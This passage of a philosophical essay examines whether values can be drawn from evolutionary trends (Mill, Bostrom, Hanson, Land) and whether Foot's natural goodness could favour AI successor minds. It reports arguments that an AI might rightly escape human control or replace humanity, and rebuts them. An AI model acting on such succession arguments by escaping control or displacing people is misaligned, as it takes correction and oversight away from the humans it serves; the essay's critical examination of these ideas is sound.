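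### What else a process can favor

Trends that people can influence avoid the action-guidance objection, but Mill asked why anyone who cites nature as a reason for doing some things doesn't cite it for all of them: "If not all things, why anything?" For several thousand years, states with armies have tended to displace peoples without them, and helping this trend along would often have meant taking part in massacres. Epidemics spread by the same natural selection that produced human beings. T. H. Huxley similarly argued that the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does.

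This objection assumes that massacres and epidemics are bad. A defender could deny that without contradicting himself. But he is trying to persuade people that whatever a process favors is good, and most of them are much surer that massacres are bad than they could ever be of his premise.

Mill suggests why people may respect a large natural process anyway. A hurricane or the night sky fills us with awe because of its size and power. He thought this feeling was closer to terror than to moral admiration, and we can feel it just as strongly about something that is about to kill us.

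### An economy with nobody in it

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how competition could keep producing complex and intelligent things while removing everything we care about. He imagines that people learn to "upload" themselves by scanning their brains and running them as computer programs. Some uploads make many copies of themselves, then find that they can save effort by buying skills from specialists. An upload that needs to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module, and later rents modules that write its letters and make decisions about its personal life.

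Uploads who prefer to think for themselves are like people who knit their own sweaters. They enjoy it, but over time they lose to more efficient rivals. The result might be a collection of modules that trade with one another, much richer and cleverer than we are, but in which nobody feels anything. Bostrom says this would be, in a sense, "an uninhabited society". We value companies for what they do for people, and this society would have no people to benefit.

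In another of his scenarios, minds remain conscious but spend all their time on dull work, such as improving the eighth decimal place of some economic statistic. We enjoy jokes, friendship and music partly because creatures who enjoyed them did well in the past, and such creatures may not always do well.

Average incomes have risen for two hundred years, but Bostrom argues that economies have outgrown populations only because people don't want as many children as possible and children take years to grow up. An upload could copy itself at once. If an upload and its copies doubled in number every week, there would be over a million of them after twenty weeks. No economy grows that fast, so income per head would fall until the uploads could barely afford to run.

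Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a way of showing off, like the peacock's tail. A bank learns more about a customer's wealth from his statements than from his expensive watch, and uploads might likewise hire auditors to inspect one another's minds directly. Showing off can also be worthless, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

Bostrom doesn't claim that any of this will happen, and he admits that minds organized roughly like ours may be the most efficient. Jezos and bayeslord could also be right that unconscious minds will lose out. But the indiscriminateness objection doesn't depend on a forecast, because if the uninhabited society is even possible, then complexity, intelligence and energy use could all keep rising in a world where nothing is good for anyone. Bostrom makes the same point with a plague that kills all mammals.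 The germs would have proved fitter, but their victory still wouldn't be good.

### Choosing the trend

Anyone who wanted to support the trend in temperature would first have to pick a starting date. On an April evening, the temperature may have been falling since lunch and rising since January, and the earth is much cooler than it was fifty million years ago.

People who derive values from trends have the same problem. According to Bostrom, incomes have risen for two centuries but may fall to subsistence if reproduction becomes easy. He also thinks that people have cooperated politically on an ever larger scale over the long run, and that this trend would end in a single world authority if it continued. One believer in trends could cite this in favor of world government, while another could cite billions of years of natural selection in favor of free competition.

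The direction of a trend depends on what we measure as much as on when we start. The world uses more energy in most years than it did the year before, a trend Jezos would welcome, but it also uses less energy for each dollar's worth of goods, which Ostwald would have welcomed. Women's schooling has risen for generations, but selection on genes may have favored less schooling, since Bostrom cites a finding that university-educated women had 35% lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling.

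Daston shows that political appeals to nature have also changed sides. The French revolutionaries of 1789 blamed bad government on ignorance of people's natural rights. Not long afterward, Thomas Malthus argued that the "inevitable laws of our nature" would divide any society of equals into owners and laborers again, and by the middle of the nineteenth century conservatives were the ones appealing to nature. People on both sides could point to something real in nature, but they chose what to point to according to their politics.

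### An evolutionist against succession

Even people who agree about which process matters can draw opposite conclusions from it. In 2026 an opponent of successionism addressed an argument to "Galaxy-brain Gavin", an imaginary person who values the long-term flourishing of intelligence and doesn't mind what form it takes. Gavin sounds like someone who would welcome AI successors. The essayist argued that he should prefer humanity:

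1. Our ancestors improved all the way from the primordial soup to modern civilization, while AI has improved for a short time and mostly because people improved it.
2. The longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting (a rule of thumb called the Lindy effect).
3. So humanity is more likely than AI to go on improving for a long time.
4. So someone who values continued evolution should not let AI destroy humanity.

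The essayist imagines replacing all the world's ants with new ones as clever as pigeons but without the instincts to dig nests, lay trails to food or look after their young. The new ants would soon die out, leaving no ants at all. A superintelligent AI might also lack some trait that nobody knows is essential. The essayist guesses that this trait is the right amount of stability, because a mind too cautious about changing itself would get stuck, and one too eager might fall apart.

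The ants give Gavin a good reason to be careful, since he couldn't undo the mistake. The Lindy effect is much weaker support, because the answer depends on what we time. In one simple version of the rule, something that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *b*) of lasting another *b* years. Here are the chances of lasting another million years:

| What we time | Age in years | Chance |
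|---|---|---|
| AI | 70 | 0.007% |
| Industrial civilization | 250 | 0.025% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 23% |
| Life on earth | 4 billion | 99.97% |

Humanity looks much more likely to last than AI, but if we compare AI with industrial civilization, neither has much chance of lasting. Sutton, who thinks of designed minds as the next stage of the process that produced us, could count all four billion years of that process as AI's history.

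One reader objected that Gavin could let AI take over and keep some humans alive to get it out of any rut. The essayist answered that the AI's own values might be the rut, in which case people would need enough power to overrule it. That seems right, and it gives Gavin a reason to keep humans in control for now. But a successionist can share all of Gavin's values and simply be more optimistic about AI, so valuing evolution doesn't settle whether to welcome a successor. The essayist also didn't derive that value from evolution, since the argument starts from a person who already wants intelligence to flourish.

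### The trend as a sign

A defender of trends might accept all these examples and say that he never thought a trend made anything good. He uses it only as a criterion, or sign, of what is good, which Moore considered harmless, and a sign can be useful even if it sometimes misleads.

To trust a sign, we need a record of its successes. Bostrom uses "Panglossian" for the view that we have such a record, because evolution and then technology have led to minds, knowledge and longer lives. He replies that we would see this record even if such success were very rare. Suppose life died out on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it began, before thinking beings evolved. People on the remaining planet would look back on an unbroken rise from microbes to themselves and might conclude that life usually turns out well.

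This doesn't discredit the whole record. Humans could wonder about their origins long before they had vaccines, so our being here to ask doesn't guarantee that we would see the improvements of the last two hundred years. Those improvements are fair evidence about technology in the conditions of that period. But, as with any criterion, the defender needs some other way of knowing that health and knowledge are good.

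### Only some trends

Another reply is that only certain trends count. A critic of e/acc asked why we shouldn't let viruses spread, since that too is the will of the universe. A defender answered that the goal is to expand life, not to let everything happen, and that a virus that wiped out humanity would be bad because we have the best chance of taking life to other planets.

This view is clear, and it distinguishes the virus from the vaccine. But it no longer depends on any trend in the universe, because the defender values the expansion of life and would have the same reason to pursue it if life were shrinking. It also has the strange implications that a pandemic is bad because fewer rockets get built, and that Bostrom's uninhabited society is acceptable if its modules count as life and spread quickly. If the defender requires that the life be conscious, he adds another value.

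Mill discussed people who thought that some part of nature, if not the whole, must show what the Creator wants. He said their choice of part would be "perfectly arbitrary" unless they based it on what was good. But then they must know what is good before they consult nature. Chaisson's readers have to do something similar if they want his measure to favor people over mice or the dying Sun.

### Limits and goals

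Defenders can also say that trends limit what we can achieve without setting our goals. Mill agreed. He noted that nobody can disobey the law of gravity, but a person crossing a narrow bridge with no parapet must attend to the laws of balance to avoid falling into the river. Mill wanted to replace the advice to follow nature with advice to study it. He called this a rule of prudence, for carrying out our wishes "whatever they may be", so it serves bad aims as well as good ones.

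The economist Robin Hanson takes this approach in his Overcoming Bias post *On Evolved Values*. People have a jumble of desires, such as for sex and status, that once led to many descendants. Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants, biological or artificial, will simply want more descendants and know that they do, because one clear aim works better than a jumble when conditions keep changing. He doesn't expect a strong world government to prevent this, because selection would then favor whoever was best at winning its support.

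Hanson and Bostrom disagree about what to do. Bostrom thinks a world authority could tax outsourcing and subsidize the kinds of mind we value, so that evolution would favor them, though he warns that such an authority might become a permanent tyranny. Hanson thinks the only escape is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, and that a civilization that did so would risk decay.

Hanson admits that you may decide not to play this game, but says you must then accept that people like you will become a smaller and smaller part of the future. He gives the example of building a useful bridge and having fewer descendants as a result. Later generations would then have fewer builders and so fewer bridges, and he asks whether civilization is really better off. This is a good question for someone who wants bridges in a thousand years as well as now, but it would mean nothing to someone who didn't care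 about bridges.

Whether a shrinking share is a loss also depends on what a person wants. Suppose a community of 1,000 people grows by 1% a year for 700 years, while its rivals start with the same number and grow by 2%. The community ends up with about a million members and its rivals with about a billion, so its share falls from half to a tenth of one percent. A member who wanted her way of life to continue should be delighted. Bostrom would still call this a disaster if the rivals' lives were empty, because the rivals would have used up resources that could have supported many more good lives. The growth rates don't establish his premise that more good lives are better, or the reason Hanson needs for people to care about their share.

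### If every value evolved

The indiscriminateness objection relies on our judgment that plagues and empty economies are bad. A defender can ask where that judgment came from:

1. Natural selection shaped all our values, including our horror of plagues.
2. So when we judge evolution by our values, we use a standard that evolution happened to give us.
3. The direction of evolution doesn't depend on what any one species happens to want.
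4. So it is the only neutral standard.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that evolution has shaped us deeply, though it leaves open how deeply. *Of Machines and Monkeys*, by the blogger Pollack, discusses a post in which Nick Land, a British philosopher and an important influence on accelerationism, goes further. Land starts from the fact that nearly any goal requires certain means, such as staying alive, gaining resources and using them efficiently. He holds that these means are the only real purposes, and that everything else we value for its own sake is a means that has outgrown its use. On this view, parental love is a way of spreading genes that parents have mistaken for an end in itself.

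Pollack grants that Land may be right about where our values came from. But Pollack says that if nature is all there is and it has no purposes, he is free to choose any goal he likes, and he might choose the health and happiness of human societies. Land prefers to maximize intelligence, even if human concerns are abandoned. If its evolutionary origin discredits our dislike of plagues, Land's preference for intelligence is discredited too, because his brain also evolved. An argument that undermines every value can't leave evolution's direction as the only remaining standard.

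Calling a standard "neutral" also obscures the fact that someone chose it. Suppose three biased brothers are fighting over a farm. Tossing coins for it or giving it to the brother whose name comes first in the alphabet would be neutral, but neither method would show who ought to have it. If one brother proposed that whoever ends up with the farm should keep it, the others would point out that he was the strongest. Evolution's direction is like his proposal, since it favors whatever leaves the most copies of itself.

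Land also imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that will make him much more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks that if Gandhi refuses, he must trust something more than he trusts intelligence, and that he can't defend this without using his intelligence. But a woman can use her car to get to the hospital without caring more about driving than about her health, and Gandhi can likewise use his intelligence to protect his nonviolence. As one reader pointed out, he could also look for a pill that was less likely to change his values, or think harder about what would count as corrupting them.

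A defender of Land proposed lining up a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human being. Curiosity seems to increase along the line, and we wouldn't want those behind us to impose their morals on us, so perhaps we shouldn't impose ours on the minds ahead. This is a fair warning against complacency. But we reject chimpanzee morals because chimpanzees kill their neighbors, not because they are less intelligent, and we would object to the minds ahead of us if they killed their neighbors too.

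Learning how a value evolved can still be a good reason to doubt it. People who learn that their fear of strangers probably helped small bands survive raids may decide that it is a poor guide to a modern city, because most strangers there are harmless and it is unfair to treat harmless people as enemies. Their sense of fairness evolved too, but they can reach this conclusion without asking which of the two feelings evolution now favors.

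## Natural goodness and whether it could favor successor minds

The British philosopher Philippa Foot also looked for values in nature, but she did so by comparing each living thing with its own kind, which doesn't require nature to have an overall direction. An oak with shallow roots is a poor oak, and in *Natural Goodness* (2001) she argued that an unjust person is defective in the same sense.

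Foot turned to moral philosophy in 1945, when news of the concentration camps reached Oxford. Several leading philosophers held that moral judgments express a speaker's attitudes. In Voorhoeve's interview with her, *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), Foot recalls thinking that if they were right, an argument with a Nazi could end only in a stand-off. She wanted there to be facts that made the Nazi wrong.

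### How a wolf can be defective

Foot started from the work of her student Michael Thompson on sentences such as "The wolf hunts in packs", which appear in field guides and nature documentaries. Thompson calls them natural-history judgments and argues in *The Representation of Life* that they are neither universal nor statistical. "The domestic cat has four legs" is true although some cats have three, and "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying" is true although most mayflies die long before they can breed.

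Natural-history judgments also combine differently from statistics. If cats have four legs and cats have two eyes, then cats have four legs and two eyes. But if 60% of the people in a town own a car and 60% own a dog, as few as 20% may own both. As Thompson notes, if we keep combining true judgments about cats, we will probably end up with a description that no cat has ever fitted.

We need to know how a creature lives before we can tell what interferes with it, so we can't explain "Cats have four legs" just by adding "if nothing interferes". A newborn bobcat will die if its mother leaves it alone and grow if she nurses it. Nobody thinks of her nursing as interference, because we already know that bobcats nurse their young.

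Thompson thinks we rely on such knowledge whenever we describe something as alive. When a bacterium's cell divides, it is reproducing, but when a cell in your arm divides, you are growing or healing. To tell which is going on, we have to know what kind of creature the cell belongs to. He calls this kind its life-form, and he uses it to explain what a defect is:

1. The S is F.
2. This S is not F.
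3. So this S is defective in that it is not F.

In Foot's narrower version, a missing feature can be a defect only if that feature plays a part in the creature's life. The blue tit has a blue patch, but as far as Foot knew the patch does nothing for the bird, so a blue tit without one is merely unusual. A peacock needs its colorful tail to get a mate, so a drab peacock is defective.

### From roots to promises

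Here is the same pattern in a plant, an animal and a person:

| | How the kind lives | The individual | The defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Oaks have deep roots, which hold up a heavy tree | This oak's roots are shallow | In its roots |
| Wolf | Wolves hunt in packs, which lets them kill large prey | This wolf eats but never joins the hunt | In its behavior |
| Human being | Human beings rely on one another's promises | This man breaks his word whenever it suits him | In his will |

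For the third case, Foot used an idea of Elizabeth Anscombe's. People often need others to do things but can't force them. A fisherman can lend his boat to a neighbor for a month, without following her around, if he can count on her promise to return it. Human beings would live much worse without some way of binding one another like this.

Foot distinguished this view from utilitarianism. She thought we should sometimes keep a promise even when keeping it doesn't produce the best results. If the neighbor secretly keeps a boat that the fisherman has forgotten about, nobody may ever be worse off, but the neighbor still lacks something people need in one another. Foot also thought other considerations could outweigh a promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, she allowed that a person might break a trivial promise to take an unexpected chance at something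 they had wanted for years.

Foot thought that reason makes a large difference to how we evaluate people. An animal goes for the good thing it sees, whereas human beings "go for what they see as good". So a person, unlike a wolf, can be defective by failing to treat something as a reason when it is one. We can blame people for such failures, though we don't blame an oak for having weak roots.

Rosalind Hursthouse, another philosopher in this tradition, proposed a more detailed scheme in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She thinks we judge social animals by how well their parts, actions and feelings serve four ends: the individual's survival, the continuance of the species, its characteristic pleasures and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. We judge people's characters by the same ends, but she adds that our characteristic way of living is to do what we can rightly see we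 have reason to do.

### Why this is not Spencer's scale

Spencer ranked the codfish, the elephant and the civilized man on one scale, whereas Foot judges a codfish only by what is characteristic of codfish. A tapeworm with good hooks and an elephant with a good trunk are both sound, and neither is better than the other in the sense of "good" she is explaining.

For the same reason, the direction of evolution doesn't matter to Foot. Suppose wolves gradually became solitary hunters. A wolf that hunted alone would then be sound, though it would once have been defective. Foot could describe both ways of life, but she would have no reason to call the change progress or decline. Thompson says natural-history judgments are neither hypotheses about the past nor forecasts.

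The action-guidance objection doesn't apply to Foot's view, because the neighbor can succeed or fail at being a trustworthy human being, whereas entropy rises whether or not she returns the boat.

Foot also allows the standard to change with a kind's circumstances. City foxes need speed less than country foxes because they can find food without it. But she doesn't adjust the standard for places where a kind doesn't naturally live, such as zoos. A gentle lion might be convenient for a zoo, but it would still be defective. When Voorhoeve asked why the species should matter more than the herd or the society, she said there might be no strict boundaries. She thought people's ways of life differ enough to make some virtues vary, though everyone needs courage, temperance and wisdom.

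### Good what?

Moore's test was to say that something is more evolved, or pleasant, and then ask whether it is good. In *Good and Evil* (1956), Geach argued that this question is incomplete because "good" works like "big" rather than "red". If you can see that a distant object is red, and your color-blind friend can see that it is a car, together you know that it is a red car. But a big flea is not a big animal, so "big" has no definite meaning until we know what the thing is. Similarly, you couldn't find out that something is a good car by learning from one person that it is good and from another that it is a car.

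If Geach is right, "Is it good?" always means "Is it a good so-and-so?" That helps Foot, because she is explaining what makes a good human being, not what goodness is in general. It also creates a problem for deriving values from trends. "A universe with more complexity is better" has the form "an S that is F is better", but we have no idea what universes are supposed to be like. Geach says that "event" is equally empty. He thought Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good or bad act by his murderers, but that it was senseless to ask whether it was a good or bad event.

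Geach goes too far here. Pigden argues in *Identifying Goodness* that "good" can be relative to a kind, as Geach says, but doesn't have to be. A land mine may be an excellent land mine, and it may still be bad that anyone made it. People who say this aren't confused about what land mines are for. Most of us also think it was bad that the Black Death happened, without first asking what kind of event it was. Foot shared some of Geach's suspicion, and said that she couldn't get her feet on the ground with ideas like "the best state of affairs".

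Pigden also thinks it is hard to explain the attributive "good" in natural terms when the subject is morality. Even if we know that a woman has every trait human beings need, whether she is a good human being still seems to be an open question in Moore's sense. So Geach's point blocks one way of asking Moore's question, but Foot still needs the reply that other naturalists base on the example of water and H2O.

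Geach also saw that someone might accept that adultery is a bad human act and still ask why he shouldn't commit it. He thought the question was fair and that the only relevant answer appeals to something the questioner wants. He argued that someone who isn't buying a car needn't care which cars are good, but everyone has to choose how to act, so calling a way of acting good or bad matters to everyone. The argument is ingenious, but a man may care a lot about how he acts without caring whether he acts as a sound human being.

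### What hearts are for

The philosopher William FitzPatrick thinks evolutionary biology undermines the comparison between virtues and roots. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*, he asks how we know that the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a noise, which doctors also find useful. The usual answer is that natural selection shaped hearts because they pumped blood. But selection favors whatever spreads the genes responsible for it, and it promotes an animal's welfare only when that helps to spread them. So an animal may function exactly as it should without flourishing, and ethics seems to be about flourishing.

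Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, discusses an example of this kind. Some bull elk die fighting over females in the fall. Fighting is part of how elk live, so on Foot's view it belongs to their good, yet it seems bad for them. Lott argues that injury is bad for an elk because it stops the elk from running, feeding and doing the other things elk do, but that exercising its strength in the fight is good for it. He admits we can imagine a safer way for elk to breed, but says we would judge it by how well it fitted the rest of an elk's life.

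Lott first made his more general defense in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?* (2012). Defenders of Foot reply that she and Thompson are using a different idea of function from the evolutionary one. William Harvey knew nothing about natural selection when he showed in 1628 that the heart circulates the blood; he was describing how the parts of an animal work together to keep it alive. Parisa Moosavi, another defender, grounds this idea in biology with an account on which functions serve the organism's flourishing. Roughly, the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a beating noise, because pumping helps to maintain the animal, and so the heart itself, and the noise doesn't.

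This answer seems good for hearts, but it is less helpful for justice, because a ruthless person can keep himself alive very well. Moosavi accepts that biology doesn't tell us the details of human flourishing.

### When the kind itself is cruel

On Foot's account, if killing other males' cubs is part of how lions live, a male that takes over a pride and spares the cubs is defective. Foot can accept this, since nobody thinks lions should be kind. But human beings have also massacred their neighbors for as long as we have records. If "Human beings hate outsiders" belongs to our natural history, a person who is friendly to outsiders is defective too.

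Foot can reply that a practice doesn't belong in the natural history just because it is common, as the mayfly shows. She also denies that human good is the same as animal good. In her view, being unable to have children is a defect, but choosing not to have them isn't in itself a bad choice. Justice may even require people to give up their lives.

These replies make the view more humane but raise the question of what belongs in our natural history. "Human beings keep their promises" and "Human beings keep their promises when somebody is watching" both describe a great deal of human behavior. Hursthouse's four ends don't quite settle the choice between them, because a tribe could live long, breed, enjoy itself and run smoothly by enslaving the tribe next door. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2, "Good Roots and Good Wolves"* similarly objects that the scheme can't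 explain why some ways of pursuing the four ends are good and others are not.

Thompson answers that we know the human life-form "from inside", as he puts it in an appendix to *The Representation of Life*, and not by observing people the way we observe bobcats. He develops the point in *Apprehending Human Form* (2007), a lecture against an "exaggerated empiricism" about our knowledge of ourselves. On his view, human beings treat the injustice of an act as a reason not to do it, and this is part of what makes them the kind of creature they are. He admits that our confidence in justice must at some level be groundless.

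Thompson also accepts that rational creatures elsewhere might care only about their own long-term interests, or might think, like Callicles in Plato's *Gorgias*, that the strong should take what they want. If such creatures are possible, their way of reasoning would be sound for them. Thompson isn't sure that the idea is coherent, but he thinks Foot has to allow for it.

### McDowell's wolf

In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), the philosopher John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf used to join the hunt on impulse, but now it can ask why it should, and it may notice that it could lie in the grass and still get some of the meat. It can agree that wolves in general need to hunt together and still ask why it should hunt today. A creature with reason can consider facts about its species when deciding what to do, and it may decide that they matter little.

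Levy (2009) similarly grants that Foot may have described some sort of goodness, but denies that it can be the foundation of practical rationality.

Foot answers that the wolf assumes the wrong account of reasons. It thinks it has a reason to hunt only if hunting serves its own desires. Foot had once believed something like this about people, until the philosopher Warren Quinn asked why we should care so much about being rational if a rational person could behave despicably. She pressed Voorhoeve with the example of a young smoker who says he doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years. Voorhoeve was inclined to think that the smoker was missing something, whatever he cared about. Foot replied that it is hard to explain why without also granting that people have reason to be just, since they need both prudence and justice.

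Philippa Foot makes a strong argument against the idea that reasons come only from desires. She supports it with the case of a farm boy from the Sudetenland who accepted execution by the Nazis rather than join the SS. His choice seems rational even though he may have badly wanted to live.

But the boy told his parents that he would rather die than stain his conscience with "such deeds of horror". He was thinking about the victims, so learning from biologists that men of his age characteristically join armies would have given him no reason to change his mind. Foot can accept this, because on the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nature guides our reasoning without directly determining what we should do. But the more she relies on this reply, the more her view rests on our conviction that an act's cruelty is a reason not to do it, and the less it rests on anything a naturalist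 could observe.

### Could a machine have a life-form?

Foot and Thompson were writing about living things. To apply their view to artificial minds, we have to know whether a machine could have its own way of life or only a purpose somebody gave it.

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have an internal source of their characteristic changes, and artifacts, which lack one. An acorn grows into an oak, but a pile of lumber doesn't grow into a house. Thompson draws the line differently. "The carburetor mixes air and fuel" looks like a natural-history judgment, but it is true only because someone thought of carburetors, whereas redwoods made sugar for millions of years before anyone knew it.

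By this test, when we call today's AI models good or bad, we are often judging how well they serve people's purposes. A chatbot that invents court cases is bad because lawyers need real cases. Foot called this kind of goodness secondary. A pig that fattens quickly is good for the farmer, but that doesn't make it a healthy pig.

Neural networks don't fit the test neatly. Their developers don't design most of what goes on inside them, and researchers discover it afterward, somewhat as biologists do. Someone who follows FitzPatrick's account of function could say that a mechanism's function is whatever effect led training to preserve it. But training preserves whatever scores well, which needn't be good for the network, just as genes can spread without benefiting the animal that carries them.

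A clear case is easier to imagine in the future. Suppose machines outlive their makers by a thousand years, repairing themselves and building new ones. An observer might write that these machines move their memories underground before a solar storm. This could be true before anyone wrote it, and a machine that couldn't do it would be defective, whatever its makers had wanted. On Thompson's view, being made of silicon wouldn't rule out having a life-form, because DNA would be no part of what "life" means even if all living things turned out to contain it. Having had a maker wouldn't rule it out either. He imagines God creating an animal because he wants pink fur along the banks of the Monongahela, and says this would make no difference to what the animal's parts are for.

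FitzPatrick thinks that natural functions might have supported ethics if a benevolent designer had made us to flourish. Artificial minds do have designers, who could be benevolent. But companies mostly build machines to be useful to customers, and a mind built to enjoy endless paperwork might function perfectly even if we didn't think it had been well treated.

What is good for such a mind might be quite unlike what is good for us. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that empathy, as a state of the human nervous system, has no direct counterpart in AI, so what is "natural" differs between humans and AI. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI without feelings couldn't sensibly seek pleasure but could aim to learn, develop its abilities or help the needy. On Foot's view, something without feelings can still have a good, as an oak does.

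### A good of its own

A machine with a life-form would have a good of its own, and some philosophers think this matters morally. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* (2018) proposes a pyramid of moral status that places having a good of one's own near the bottom, sentience higher, and moral agency at the top. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that if we owe such beings anything, we would not owe them less because we made them, and might owe them more, as parents do to their children.

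Natural goodness gives humans no reason to step aside for successor minds. A shepherd can agree that wolves have a good of their own, and that it would be wrong to torment them, without having to give them the sheep. Parents owe their son food, care and an education, but they don't have to hand over their life's work while they are still doing it. Sutton could call designed minds a new stage of the universe, but Foot's account of goodness doesn't rank stages, so a sound machine would be good as a machine of its kind without being better than a human.

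### Reason as the kind that counts

A defender of successor minds could try to get around this by finding a kind to which humans and machines both belong:

1. What matters most about human beings is practical reason, the ability to act on reasons.
2. Artificial minds could have practical reason too.
3. So humans and such minds belong to one kind, rational agents.
4. A member of a kind is better the better it does what is characteristic of the kind.
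5. So a machine that reasons better than we do is a better member of our own kind.

The third line of argument has some appeal. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if there are objective moral values, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would come to share them, because this requires only that humans and machines both be rational agents able to recognize them. The paper uses this to explain how an AI might become moral without our controlling it. A successionist could add that if such a machine saw moral truths more clearly than we do, our objection to its taking over would be mere loyalty to our own species.

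Thompson's view gives us a reason to reject the third line. He compares practical reason to eyesight. A person who can't tell a ripe tomato from a green one has defective sight, but a cat that can't does not. Eagles see farther than we do, but that doesn't make them better members of a kind called "things that see", because there is no way of life that all seeing things share. Thompson thinks practical reason may also take several forms, and that Kant was wrong to expect the same form in everything that reasons. A machine that pursued its aims brilliantly but cared nothing for justice might therefore be sound by the standard of its own kind and still be no guide for us.

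Kantians hold that reason is the same for everyone, and they might be right. But then the argument's standard comes from reason, and the argument no longer depends on anything in nature.

Even if we accept the whole argument, it doesn't follow that the better member should replace the worse, just as a stranger who would make better use of a house has no right to take it. Among human beings, reasoning well includes respecting what belongs to others. So machines that reasoned well by our standard would not push us aside.

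People might hand over their power to successor minds willingly, as an old farmer hands the farm to his daughter. Foot would ask whether they were acting well as human beings, and the answer would depend on what they were giving up and why. She thought people need family, friendship and hope for the future. Someone who gave those up on other people's behalf, because a cleverer being could use the land, would be treating human needs as if they didn't count.

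Foot's view is less helpful to people who want humanity to last forever. The extinction of dodos doesn't mean that any dodo was defective, and we can't tell from the standard for a good dodo whether there should be any dodos. Hursthouse's view is more helpful, because she counts the continuance of the species among the ends by which we judge a creature's traits. By that standard, people who didn't care whether any human beings came after them would probably be missing something. But the machines could have an equally good reason, by their own standard, to care about machines. If we asked whether a universe with them would be better than one with us, Geach would ask what makes a universe good.
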